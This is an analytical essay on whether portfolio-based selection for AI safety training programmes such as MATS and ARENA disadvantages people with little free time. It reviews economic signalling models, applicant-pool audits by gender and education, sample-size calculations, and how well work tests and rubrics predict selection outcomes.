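The result depends on the selector's initial cut-off. In the example, it is lenient enough that nobody from the disadvantaged group is wrongly rejected, which leaves plenty of room to raise it. Critics of AI safety programmes describe the opposite situation. Hu and colleagues also show that, for two groups of equal size with evenly spread quality and proportional costs, the selector chooses the strict cut-off when each additional point costs more than the one before. Its only errors are then rejections of qualified people in the high-cost group. A partial subsidy would therefore give this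 selector no reason to raise the cut-off, so disadvantaged candidates would gain. If portfolio work gets harder to improve the longer someone works on it, the paradox is less of a worry than the headline result suggests.

Entry programmes also differ from this model in having a fixed number of places, which matters more. If grants raise many applicants' scores, the score needed to win a place rises whether or not the selector wants it to, so the safeguard isn't available. Suppose a funder pays Ben to match Ana's 400 hours. He scores 100 and takes the only place, after the two of them have spent 800 hours. With a 40-hour limit instead of the grant, he still takes the place, but they spend only 80 hours between them. The limit saves each of them 360 hours and saves the funder the money. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result, that in some cases the selector and both groups would all prefer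 a world in which nobody could raise their score. Ana would still prefer neither remedy, because without them she gets the place.

### Compared with selling places

The case against portfolios looks weaker when the alternative is making people pay for entry. In 1999 the economists Raquel Fernández and Jordi Galí compared two ways of assigning students to schools of different quality: a market, in which students buy places, and a tournament, in which the best schools take the students who produce the strongest signals. If some students can't borrow enough to pay for the school that suits them, the tournament matches ability to schools better. It may also leave society richer overall, even though students spend resources on signals.

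*Education and Borrowing Constraints* reaches a similar conclusion about exams. When students face borrowing limits, exams always match them to schools better than markets do, but they leave people with more to consume only if the exam is powerful enough. This gives some support to defenders of portfolios, since asking for a replication is probably fairer than asking for an expensive master's degree. But exams have this advantage because more able students can produce the signal with less effort, and in the Ana and Ben example a point takes everyone the same 20 hours.

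### Where the argument fails

The conclusion about Ana and Ben depends on assumptions that may not hold. Each row of this table shows how a different assumption changes their scores.

| Assumption | Ana | Ben | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 85 | Ana |
| After 100 hours, a point takes 60 hours | 80 | 85 | Ben |
| Ben earns a point every 8 hours | 90 | 92.5 | Ben |
| The selector deducts a point per 20 hours, and both report honestly | 70 | 80 | Ben |
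| The same deduction, but Ana reports 100 hours | 85 | 80 | Ana |

Each extra hour of work may add less than the one before. Ana's first replication shows that she can do the work, and her fourth may add little. If each point after the first 100 hours takes more than 30 hours, Ben comes out ahead. Selectors partly control this, because they can ask for one piece of work and ignore the rest. Diminishing returns don't help someone with no free hours, who has no first replication to show.

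Ability may also make the work much faster, which would bring back Spence's condition. Ben would have to earn a point every 10 hours, twice Ana's rate, just to tie with her, because she has four times as many hours. Some researchers may well be that much faster than others, but a selector can't tell from a finished project how long it took.

Selectors can correct for circumstances if they know them. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, writing about test-optional colleges, quote a 2024 report in which Dartmouth College says it reads test scores in context, including whether the applicant's school is in a lower-income community. A college can look up a school's location, but an entry programme has no similar record of an applicant's free time, and applicants who know that reported hours count against them have a reason to understate them. If Ben reports his hours honestly, Ana beats him by claiming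 any number below 200.

A rough correction would need less information. A CV shows whether someone had a full-time job while they built the portfolio, and a six-point bonus for having one would be enough to put Ben first. But the bonus would also go to some employed people with plenty of free time, and an unemployed parent with none wouldn't get it. The published weights for MATS's summer 2026 rubric include no correction for available time.

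### Displaying skill or building it

In the argument so far, the hours change only what the selector sees. But someone who spends 400 hours replicating papers probably learns something, and the right remedy depends on how much they learn.

The best evidence that preparation can improve a signal comes from Brazil. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied a national exam that began as a measure of school quality. From 2009, federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times in different states. Similar students therefore took the same exam at low or high stakes, and Reyes and colleagues compared how the results changed as the stakes rose.

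The gap in average scores between private and public school students widened by about 10%, as critics of portfolios would predict, since private schools and paid courses sell exam preparation. But the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed in college and graduated. The correlations rose by roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the measure, and predictions also improved among students on the same college course. Private school students improved across a wide range of skills, especially those that best predicted college results. So the preparation probably either built useful skills or revealed qualities such as persistence.

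This is a working paper, and its earnings data came too early in people's careers to settle whether the scores also became better predictors of pay. A student whose family can pay for preparation may also find it easier to stay in college, so some of the improved prediction could reflect family money helping with both. The exam is closer to a work test than to a portfolio, because everyone sits it under the same time limit and nobody can bring in 400 hours of finished work. The gap still widened, and a programme that limits its test to a few hours does not limit how long people prepare for it.

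If the unpaid hours only display skill, the programme should change the test. Formatting plots, rewriting a post in the style forum readers expect and promoting it are probably work of this kind. A task with a time limit removes most of the advantage of having more free time, and few people lose anything of value when they stop doing this work.

If the hours build skill, a different test won't help. Ana's real ability is then 90 and Ben's is 85, so a short work test will correctly put her first. Ben would reach 100 with the same 400 hours, but a test of his current ability can't detect that. The remedy is to fund his training before he competes. Selecting accurately may widen the gap over time, because Ana then gets the mentoring. Hu and colleagues warn about this kind of feedback, in which the gap seems justified because the people ahead really are better. *Education and Borrowing Constraints*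 suggests a way to target the money. When the government can observe wealth, the best scheme combines school prices with fellowships for students who are in need and can reach a set exam score. An entry programme could similarly offer a training grant to people who pass a short test and can't afford to stop earning.

Real portfolios combine lasting skill and presentation. If each makes up half of every point, Ana's true level is 80 and Ben's is 82.5, so choosing by portfolio still selects the wrong person. Ana is the better researcher today only if lasting skill makes up more than two thirds of each point.

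To estimate roughly how much public work improves applicants' skill rather than their presentation, a programme can give all its applicants the same short test and ask them, after the decision, how many hours they spent on that work. If applicants who spent many hours do no better on the test than those who spent few, the hours probably improved mostly their presentation. If they do better, the hours may have built skill, or more able people may have chosen to spend more time. Asking about earlier training and experience would help separate these explanations, but only a trial that randomly gave some applicants paid training time would settle the question.

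## Checking who applies and who gets in

If public work partly measures free time, some able people with little free time will score too low, and others won't apply. A programme can search its own records for applicants who scored too low. People who never applied aren't in those records, so the programme has to compare its applicants with an outside count of the people who could have applied.

Auditors calculate the same few ratios for each group of interest, such as women or people whose parents did not go to university.

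| Ratio | What a gap between groups may mean |
|---|---|
| Forms started ÷ eligible people | One group hears of the programme less, can't afford it or thinks it is for others |
| Forms finished ÷ forms started | The form takes too long or asks for something the group lacks |
| People who pass a stage ÷ people who enter it | The stage rewards something the group has less of |
| Places taken up ÷ places offered | Pay, visas, leave or caring duties get in the way |

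To compare two groups' places per eligible person, multiply the ratio of their application rates by the ratio of their success rates at each stage. A group that applies at half the rate of another and does equally well at every stage ends up with half as many places per eligible person.

Programmes easily overlook the second and last ratios. The MATS application data cover only completed applications, so they leave out people who gave up halfway through the form, although the form will usually have a record of them. ARENA, a five-week machine-learning course in London for people entering AI safety, selected 35 people for summer 2026, but eight of them, nearly a quarter, could not attend because of what it calls a mixture of personal circumstances. If most of the eight had jobs they couldn't leave, changing how the course selects people would not fix the problem.

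### What equal acceptance rates leave out

Suppose 1,000 people could do well in a programme, and half of them could live for six months without pay. Of those 500, 100 apply, compared with 25 of the other 500. The programme accepts 8% of applicants from each group, which is eight people and two. The acceptance rates are equal, but people who couldn't go without pay get a fifth of the places despite being half of those who could do well.

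The equal acceptance rates may not even show that selection was fair. If only the most determined and best prepared of the second 500 applied, fair selection should have accepted more than 8% of them.

The Careers Research & Advisory Centre (CRAC), a British charity, made this comparison for the early-career fellowships of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. For *Diversity of applications for Royal Society early-career fellowship programmes* (2026), CRAC filtered national records of university staff by the fellowships' eligibility rules, which left a pool of about 13,000 postdoctoral researchers. It then compared that pool with people who applied in the three application years from 2020/21 to 2022/23.

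Women were 42% of the eligible pool but only 27% of the 1,835 applicants for the main fellowships. We can turn those shares into relative application rates by dividing the ratio of women to men among applicants by the same ratio in the pool:

(27 ÷ 73) ÷ (42 ÷ 58) = 0.51

Eligible women applied at about half the rate of eligible men, but those who applied won awards at a very slightly higher rate than male applicants. An organiser who looked only at award rates would have missed the gap in applications.

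The Society's other scheme, the Dorothy Hodgkin Fellowship, is for scientists who need a flexible working pattern. Women were 75% of its 310 applicants, which CRAC attributes partly to the scheme's reputation for accommodating people with caring responsibilities. Across both schemes, women were about 34% of applicants, so the flexible scheme makes up only part of the shortfall. The terms of a programme seem to affect who applies.

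One weakness of the comparison is that about 30% of applicants to the main scheme were outside the UK when they applied, while the pool contains only people at UK universities. CRAC repeated the comparison using only UK-based applicants and got similar results overall.

### Choosing the eligible population

AI safety has no equivalent of the UK's staff records, so an organiser has to choose a rough benchmark, and the choice can determine whether women look underrepresented among applicants. Women were 31% of the MATS applicants for summer 2026 who gave their gender. The World Economic Forum (2025), citing LinkedIn, reports that women were 29.4% of people listing AI engineering skills on their profiles in 2025, up from 23.5% in 2018. The MATS share is slightly above that figure but well below the 42% of eligible postdocs in the Royal Society's fields who are women.

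Neither benchmark is quite right. LinkedIn's figure leaves out the policy researchers and mathematicians whom MATS also wants, and the Royal Society's includes biologists who may have no interest in AI. Because MATS takes applicants in several tracks, a separate benchmark for each would be better. MATS has reported that among 719 applicants to two earlier rounds, interest in AI governance leaned most towards women and interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal parts produce its answers) leaned most towards men.

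The benchmark should also not be filtered by the barrier under investigation. If a programme defines its eligible population as people with a public replication on GitHub, the audit excludes everyone who lacked the time or money to do one. People who have finished a free introductory course are a better choice, because they have shown interest and the course provider may have their contact details. This group still leaves out people who couldn't find time for a course.

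Surveys of people already in the field also make poor benchmarks because they cover only those who got in and stayed. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. MATS compared this with its own figures. Its applicants went from 4.6 men per woman for winter 2023–24 to 2.6 for summer 2024, while its winter mentors had a ratio of 12 to one. MATS asked whether the newer researchers in the survey were less male. The survey team replied that there were no major differences by experience, though a split at six months of experience gave a ratio nearer five to one. The whole sample included only about 12 women, so that ratio is weak evidence.

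### MATS applicants by gender

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers the four rounds up to summer 2026 (7.0 to 10.0). It counts the applicants who passed the mentors' bar, a measure MATS keeps separate from whether a stream ranked them. For 7.0 and 8.0, it had to use a proxy for this measure. The shares in the second and third columns below are calculated from its counts and the application totals.

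| Cohort | Gender known | Women, of those | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 of 878 | 24% | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) |
| 8.0 | 845 of 1,454 | 27% | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) |
| 9.0 | 700 of 1,296 | 29% | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 1,373 of 2,203 | 31% | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two of the four rounds and at a lower rate in the other two. Across all four, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. For summer 2026 alone, the 95% confidence intervals are 6.7% to 10.2% for men and 4.9% to 9.8% for women. The interval for the difference is more useful, and it runs from women passing 4.3 points less often than men to 1.7 points more often. The data are therefore compatible with no gap and with a fairly serious one.

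Women's share of applicants has grown in each round. MATS says the non-binary share has also grown, but it fell from 2.7% to 1.8% among applicants who gave a gender.

The bigger problem is that the gender of 830 people in summer 2026, 38% of the total, is unknown. If women are as common among them as among the rest, about 265 of them are women. Assuming the men among them passed at the usual 8.3%, the gap in pass rates between men and women would vanish if 28 of those women passed, and would nearly double, to about 2.4 points, if only 11 did. The published counts give no way to tell which is more likely.

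MATS also compared outcomes by race, but it says the groups are small, most of the intervals are wide, and many answers are missing for MATS 9.0. The Royal Society has far better records but also has to work with small numbers. Black researchers are under 2% of the UK nationals in its eligible pool, and it awards fewer than ten Dorothy Hodgkin Fellowships each year. CRAC points out that a group making up 5% of the pool would proportionally receive half an award a year, so a year with none doesn't show that selection was unfair.

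### Education, and how much the pool has grown

Applications to MATS nearly doubled between summer 2024 (MATS 6.0) and summer 2026, when they reached 2,210, including seven duplicates. They had dipped to 878 for MATS 7.0. Applications to ARENA grew even faster, from about 280 in autumn 2025 to 571 in summer 2026. ARENA selected 31 people in autumn and 35 in summer, so the share it selected fell from 11% to 6%.

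The MATS figures on applicants' highest degrees are in poor shape:

| Cohort | No degree | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

MATS concludes from this that its applicants are becoming less credentialed, with more holding only a bachelor's degree and fewer a doctorate. But the table shows the opposite trend for bachelor's degrees, and the doctoral share rose in every round until the last, when it fell from 28% to 8%. In that round, the table gives no degree level for a quarter of the applicants.

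Those missing people could account for the whole drop. If all of them had doctorates, the true share would be 33%, and if none did, it would be 8%. An organiser who believed the summary might worry less about credentials while applicants were becoming more credentialed, at least up to 9.0.

### People who apply again

The counts in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* show the stages at which returning applicants gained their advantage over first-timers in summer 2026.

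| Share ranked by at least one stream | Returning | First-time | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 15.2% (86 of 567) | 6.2% (102 of 1,633) | 9 points | 2.4 |
| Third stage, empirical track | 25.9% (72 of 278) | 14.6% (75 of 513) | 11 points | 1.8 |

At the third stage, the gap narrows as a ratio, as MATS claims, but widens in percentage points. The percentage-point difference has a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17 points, so it is too large to be noise.

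MATS also says that most of the gap arises because returning applicants clear the earlier stages more often, but its figures make this doubtful. About 49% of returning applicants reached the third stage of the empirical track, against 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Among those who reached it, streams ranked returning applicants at 1.8 times the rate of first-timers, so the streams added at least as much to the advantage as the earlier stages did. The two groups had nearly the same average score on the central rubric by then (2.51 and 2.44 out of 4), so the streams were responding to something the rubric did not measure.

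MATS offers three explanations: stronger people are more likely to try again, people's thinking about AI safety has developed by their second attempt, and they know how to fill in the form. All three may be true, but money could still affect who comes back stronger, because developing one's thinking between rounds and completing a second set of stream applications both take evenings or savings.

This affects how to read an audit. For example, a programme might rank 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, whichever of two groups they belong to. If 40% of the first group were returning applicants, but only 15% of the second, whose members have less money to fall back on, the programme would rank 9.8% of the first group and about 7.5% of the second. A statistician who controlled for previous applications would report no gap, because the adjustment removes the effect that money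 has through reapplying. It is better to publish the gap both with and without the adjustment.

A programme can partly separate applicants' improvement from their means to keep applying. It can record how far each applicant got, as MATS recommends, and then check who reapplied among those rejected at the same stage of one round. If people with full-time jobs or children reapply less often than others rejected at that stage, the need to reapply is filtering people by their circumstances. Marking both attempts with the same rubric would show how much the returning applicants had improved. A one-line question asking the others why they didn't reapply would probably be more useful than another analysis of those who did.

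The same question applies to SPAR's higher success rate for people who apply to many projects. SPAR could answer it by reporting those figures separately for applicants with and without full-time jobs.

### How people hear about a programme

Programmes have more control over where they advertise than over whether applicants have savings. ARENA deliberately advertises in narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board, established AI safety channels and its own mailing list, to reach people who already know something about AI safety. Seven of its 26 participants in summer 2026 were women, compared with 10 of 29 in the previous round. These counts don't show whether fewer women applied or fewer were accepted, and a change of three people could easily be due to chance. AISC reports that 159 people took part in the ninth AI Safety Camp, but that total doesn't show who applied.

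Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that people who came on someone's recommendation made up 51% of applications to one of BlueDot's courses and 60% of those accepted, so their acceptance rate was about 1.4 times everyone else's. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants from the forum LessWrong and 14% of those from LinkedIn advertisements. Jones thinks LessWrong readers were more likely to share BlueDot's view of the problem and to have thought about their own path.

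This may be good selection, but it also puts people outside the network at a disadvantage, and BlueDot's own measures of quality don't settle whether the selection is good. Jones counts a participant as strong if they had a top application score, submitted a high-quality project or impressed their discussion leader. By that definition, 94% of the strong participants came from richer countries, compared with 81% of the others. But a high-quality project takes spare time. Doctoral students, who Jones suggests have the most flexible time, submitted high-quality projects most often (27%), while postdocs and professors did so least often (6%). Top application scores did not predict high-quality projects either, since 14% of top-scored people produced one, compared with 12% of the rest.

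Jones also looked up a few people BlueDot had rejected and concluded that it probably should have accepted them. Any programme can do the same with 30 rejected applicants chosen at random, including some from each group in the audit. Checking what they are doing two years later would take perhaps a day.

A programme can widen its pool of applicants by advertising in new places, and it can record who applies as a result. Nawab (2026) posted a call for LASR, the paid research programme in London, to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list. If the application form asks how people heard of the programme, LASR can count how many applied from that list and what stage they reached.

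### How many people an audit needs

In summer 2026, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women passed the mentors' bar. To find out whether a gap of that size is real, we need enough people that chance alone would rarely produce it. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a true gap. These two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

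people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.083 and p₂ is 0.070. The bracket comes to 0.0761 + 0.0651 = 0.1412 and the squared gap is 0.000169, so the formula gives about 6,560 people in each group. A common correction for small counts raises this to about 6,700. The summer 2026 round had 430 women among the people whose gender was known.

Having more men than women helps a little. With about 2.1 men for each woman, as in that round, the programme would need about 4,700 women and 10,000 men, or 11 rounds of the same size. At three rounds a year that would take nearly four years, and MATS would surely change its process again in that time. Even with the four cohorts combined (2,376 men and 989 women), the interval for the gap runs from 1.6 points in women's favour to 2.4 points in men's. MATS is therefore right that its move to central, partly blinded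 review produced no dramatic shift between men and women, but a smaller one would not have shown up in these data.

One round can still answer other questions:

| Question, using the summer 2026 numbers | Smallest gap one round can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Do women and men pass the mentors' bar at the same rate? | 8.3% against about 4.5% |
| Do they reach the third stage at the same rate? | About 8 points, for example 39% against 31% |
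| Does women's share of applicants match a benchmark? | About 3.5 points |

There is good reason to audit the scored rubric before the offers, because rare outcomes such as offers are hard to compare, while more than a third of applicants reached the third stage. The rubric also eliminated 1,187 people and marks down experience from distant fields. Comparing the applicant pool with a benchmark is easier still. The Royal Society's 15-point shortfall among 1,835 applicants is very unlikely to be due to chance.

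A small programme has too few applicants to measure gaps precisely. ARENA's 571 applications would include about 180 from women if its gender mix matched that of MATS. Programmes could ask identical questions and pool their counts, though someone who applied to seven of them would be counted seven times. Without pooling, a small programme should report its counts and uncertainty intervals each round, and should not conclude that there is no gap just because the difference is not statistically significant.

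### Questions to put to applicants

The MATS comparisons across cohorts cover gender, race, education and student status. They omit family income, parents' education, caring duties, first language, country and unpaid hours, which are the main concerns in the complaint about portfolios. An organiser couldn't tell whether savings matter from gender records alone, however many applicants they covered.

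Seven questions would fill most of the gap. Each should have a "prefer not to say" option.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How many unpaid hours did you spend in the past year on work that you showed us? | 0, 1–40, 41–150, 151–400, over 400 |
| In a typical week of that year, how many hours did you do paid work? | 0, 1–15, 16–34, 35 or more |
| How many hours a week do you look after a child or another person who depends on you? | 0, 1–9, 10–34, 35 or more |
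| For how many months could you pay your living costs without earning? | Under 1, 1–3, 4–6, 7–12, over 12 |
| Did any of your parents or guardians complete a university degree? | Yes, no, don't know |
| Is English the language you write most easily? | Yes, equally with another, no |
| In which country did you live for most of the past year? | List |

The fourth question is a substitute for asking about family income, which many people don't know and which is hard to compare between countries. The form should tell applicants to count any rent their parents would pay as support. It also needs questions about gender, ethnicity and earlier applications.

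Questions for applicants should be worded the same way each year. Until 2025, the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which matches US medical graduates to hospital training posts, asked applicants whether they were the first in their family to graduate. In 2026 it asked whether anyone in their family had graduated. "Yes" now means nearly the opposite, and NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026) warns readers not to compare the years. A change in wording is one plausible reason for a break like the one in MATS's doctoral column, though MATS does not give the cause.

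Applicants who think reviewers will see their hours or savings have a reason to misreport them, while a survey sent after rejection will get few replies. A reasonable compromise is to put the questions on the page that appears after the application is submitted, tell people that nobody involved in selection will see the answers, and keep the answers from any LLM that grades applications. The Royal Society requires applicants to complete its diversity form but lets them decline each question, which distinguishes a refusal from a question left blank for some other reason. Refusals can still be common. As many of the Society's applicants declined to say whether they had a disability as said they had one.

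Publishing the results needs some care because many people in the field know each other. Following the rules of the UK's Higher Education Statistics Agency, CRAC rounds counts to the nearest five, shows groups of one or two as zero, and gives no percentage for groups smaller than 22.5 people. MATS published a pass rate of 18.2% for the 11 non-binary applicants to MATS 9.0, two of whom passed. Under those rules, the count would be shown as zero and the percentage omitted. The programme can keep the exact figures for its own use and pool small groups over several rounds.

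## Choosing evidence that takes hours, not months

If an audit shows that a programme is losing able people who have little free time, the programme has to decide what to ask applicants for. It can require a portfolio, make one optional, or ignore public work and give everyone the same short test.

### The case for requiring a portfolio

Some qualities take weeks to show. Saha, D'Andria and Menezes (2025), in *The Open Source Resume*, asked 20 US hiring managers what they would need to see on a résumé to feel that not interviewing an entry-level applicant was a mistake. Seventeen wanted people who solve hard problems without much guidance, and 14 wanted initiative. The managers then described how a student could show these qualities through open-source work, meaning contributions to software that anyone may read and change. They typically asked for six to ten solved issues (bugs or requests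 on a project's public list) of varied difficulty and a problem the student had tackled without being asked. Some also wanted a long-running change that the student had finished. A two-hour test can't show whether someone will keep at a problem for a month with nobody checking, as research often requires.

Portfolios also compare well with the evidence selectors otherwise rely on. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examines 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD programme. Referees' ratings and letters counted for more in admission than test scores did. Referees who wrote many letters were more influential and also more informative, but their number is limited. Graduates of 12 elite US universities were twice as likely as other applicants to get into a top-ten programme. The committees may have been right to favour them,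 since they also did much better on the academic job market. But an editor changing career at 40 can still publish a replication this year, when it is too late to choose a different university.

MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type of reference, and recommends drawing mentors' attention to them. A programme that dropped portfolios and followed this advice would favour applicants with contacts in the field instead of those with free time.

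The time required weakens the case for open-source work. If each issue takes ten hours, which is a guess, six to ten issues would take 60 to 100 hours, or 10 to 17 weeks for the hypothetical engineer with six free hours a week. Saha and colleagues present open-source work as an alternative to internships. Most students from households earning over $150,000 complete an internship before graduating, compared with 35% of those from households earning under $100,000. They explain that poorer students often have to work or look after someone. Those students would have the same trouble finding 100 hours for open-source work. The managers also described what they wanted to see, so their answers don't show that people with such records perform better once hired.

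A programme that requires a portfolio can at least say exactly what counts. Saha and colleagues turned each interview into a signed list of evidence, with a promise to interview some of the students who met it. Most managers promised five interviews. An applicant who knows that six issues are enough can stop at six, while the advice to "write publicly" sets no limit.

### The case for short tests

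Short tests take less of applicants' time than building a portfolio, and everybody faces the same task. Decades of research also support them. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises how well different kinds of evidence predict job performance. The figures are correlations averaged over many studies. The last column converts them into the chance that someone in the top half on the evidence is also in the top half on performance, assuming that scores and performance follow a normal distribution. Guessing would give 50%.

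| Evidence | Estimate from 1998 | Revised estimate | Top-half scorers who perform in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The older estimates were too high because researchers overcorrected for studies usually covering only people who already have the job. Even on the lower figures, a work sample predicts job performance far better than years of experience do. The list doesn't include portfolios. A portfolio is partly a work sample, but the applicant chooses the task, how long to spend on it and who helps, so the 0.33 for work samples can't be assumed to apply.

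Applicants seem to accept such tests. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 86 samples in which people generally preferred interviews and work samples to methods less related to the job.

Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and job knowledge tests generally don't suit entry-level hiring where people learn the skills after they start. Entry programmes exist to teach, so a test for newcomers should give them the background they need and assess how they reason with it.

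The other problem is that identical conditions don't produce equal results. In the studies that Sackett and colleagues collected, Black candidates scored on average 0.67 standard deviations below White candidates on work samples and 0.23 below on structured interviews. A cut-off that admits 20% of White candidates would admit about 6.5% of Black candidates on the work samples and about 14% on the interviews. Structured interviews also predict performance better, so they are worth including even in a programme built around a test.

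The time spent on short tests also adds up. Romaniuk asked 911 people in software to recall hiring in four periods since 2005, and they remembered interviews taking increasing time and effort. The survey has serious weaknesses, because respondents volunteered through Reddit and LinkedIn, and each gave identical answers to all four questions about how far interviews differed from the job in a given period, so they can't have considered the questions separately. But its finding fits the experience of the applicant who logged 60 hours on seven AI safety programmes. Romaniuk proposes basing the test on work the new person would soon do, allowing the usual tools, and collecting no more evidence once the decision is clear. He has not yet tried this.

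### Agreement with selectors

The MATS application data can be used to compare several kinds of evidence on the same applicants. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An applicant counts as successful if at least one stream ranked them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

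| Evidence, summer 2026 | All applicants | Third stage, empirical track |
|---|---|---|
| Central rubric | 0.82 (empirical track) | 0.68 |
| Question on ranking AI risks | 0.646 | 0.612 |
| Years of involvement in AI safety | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Number of kinds of AI safety activity | 0.525 | 0.518 |
| Coding test | – | 0.606 |
| Research-taste test | – | 0.634 (takers only) |

The rubric's 0.82 is partly a result of the rubric having decided who reached the streams. The three form questions come from MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* For the first, applicants put AI risks in order of importance, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. Streams ranked 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth and 3.8% of the lowest. The question takes a few minutes. The activities behind the count, such as courses and research programmes, take weeks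 or months, and the count was barely better than guessing.

This doesn't settle the argument about portfolios. The count gives the same credit for a serious research project as for a weekend course, and it leaves out blog posts and replications. MATS suggests replacing it with a question about what the applicant built, published or contributed, which would bring the portfolio back. The risk question is also flawed because it rewards agreement with MATS. Applicants who have read the right forums will know which order to give, and the rest will know it too if the reference order leaks.

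A finding about the MATS rubric casts some doubt on the standard advice to replicate papers, which mainly demonstrates machine-learning engineering. That skill makes up 17.5% of the empirical score. But when MATS calculated which weights would have best predicted the streams' choices, engineering got the lowest weight allowed because higher scores on it went with slightly worse results. All of these applicants had reached the third stage, though, so most could probably already do the engineering.

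The research-taste test asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. Streams could choose whether to use it, and 393 or 394 people took it, depending on the analysis. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports the results.

| Grade | Takers | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
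| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Among the same people, the test predicted ranking about as well as the rubric (0.634 and 0.624). The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so using both should have improved the prediction. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the full test to the rubric raised the AUC by 0.045, with a confidence interval of −0.005 to +0.095. Adding the risk question raised it by 0.028 and the coding test by 0.011, while adding the activity count lowered it by 0.002. All the confidence intervals include zero. The streams also appear to have seen the taste-test scores, so some of the agreement between the scores and the rankings may come from mentors acting on them.

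Not every short test worked even this well. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* concludes that applicants whom streams ranked scored visibly higher on a policy writing test, but its table shows the same average (3.2) and median (3.5) for ranked and unranked applicants.

Quick measures might predict ranking better together than alone. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five measures an applicant beat the median on: the rubric, the coding test, the risk question, the taste test and the activity count. Streams ranked 8.8% of applicants who beat the median on none of them and 66.7% of the 24 who beat it on all five. But a missing score counts as not beating the median, and applicants who took the taste test already had higher rubric scores, so the rise in the ranking rate is exaggerated.

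Comparing people whose results conflicted is more useful. Streams ranked 18.2% of the 170 people who were below the median on the rubric but above it on at least two other measures, and 16.5% of the 188 people with the opposite pattern. A programme that relied on the rubric alone would prefer the second group, although mentors wanted both about equally.

### Predicting performance after admission

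Agreeing with selectors isn't the same as being right, as the coding test shows. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* follows the test, which runs on the commercial platform CodeSignal, through three cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also follows three cohorts, but covers everything reviewers recorded about the application, including the coding score, education and, in the later two cohorts, publication record.

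| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings that all application features explain | Same, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.709 | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) | None |
| 8.0 | 0.703 | −0.18 (70) | 34% (67) | 23% |
| 9.0 | 0.783 | +0.02 (71) | 26% (55) | 12% |

Two of the three cohorts exceed the 25% ceiling that MATS claims, but the last column, which is not in the MATS analysis, makes the claim look more plausible. Any set of features will explain some variation by chance, and more when there are many features and few people. There seem to be five features for cohort 7.0 and nine for each of the other two. Five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 fellows, more than the real features did. After the standard adjustment, all three cohorts fall below 25%.

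Mentors rated only the people MATS accepted, so comparing test scores with those ratings understates how well a test could predict performance. Fellows with poor coding scores got in because other parts of their applications were strong, and those strengths tend to raise their ratings.

We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose coding ability is unrelated to the rest of the application, and a programme admits the top tenth of applicants on a combined score, weighted so that the coding test predicts admission with an AUC of about 0.72. If, among all applicants, the test would have a correlation of 0.2 with later ratings and the rest of the application a correlation of 0.4, the test's correlation among those admitted is only 0.06. If both would have a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants, the test's correlation among those admitted is 0.19.

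Across the three MATS cohorts, the correlation is −0.09, with a confidence interval of about −0.23 to +0.05. This fits a useless coding test and roughly fits a weak one whose predictive value is hidden by selection, but it hardly fits a test with a correlation as high as 0.3. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, which seems right for ranking strong applicants. The data can't show whether the test helps screen out people who can't code, since MATS admitted few of them.

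The ratings are a rough measure. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four scores, so a mentor's general impression shapes all of them.

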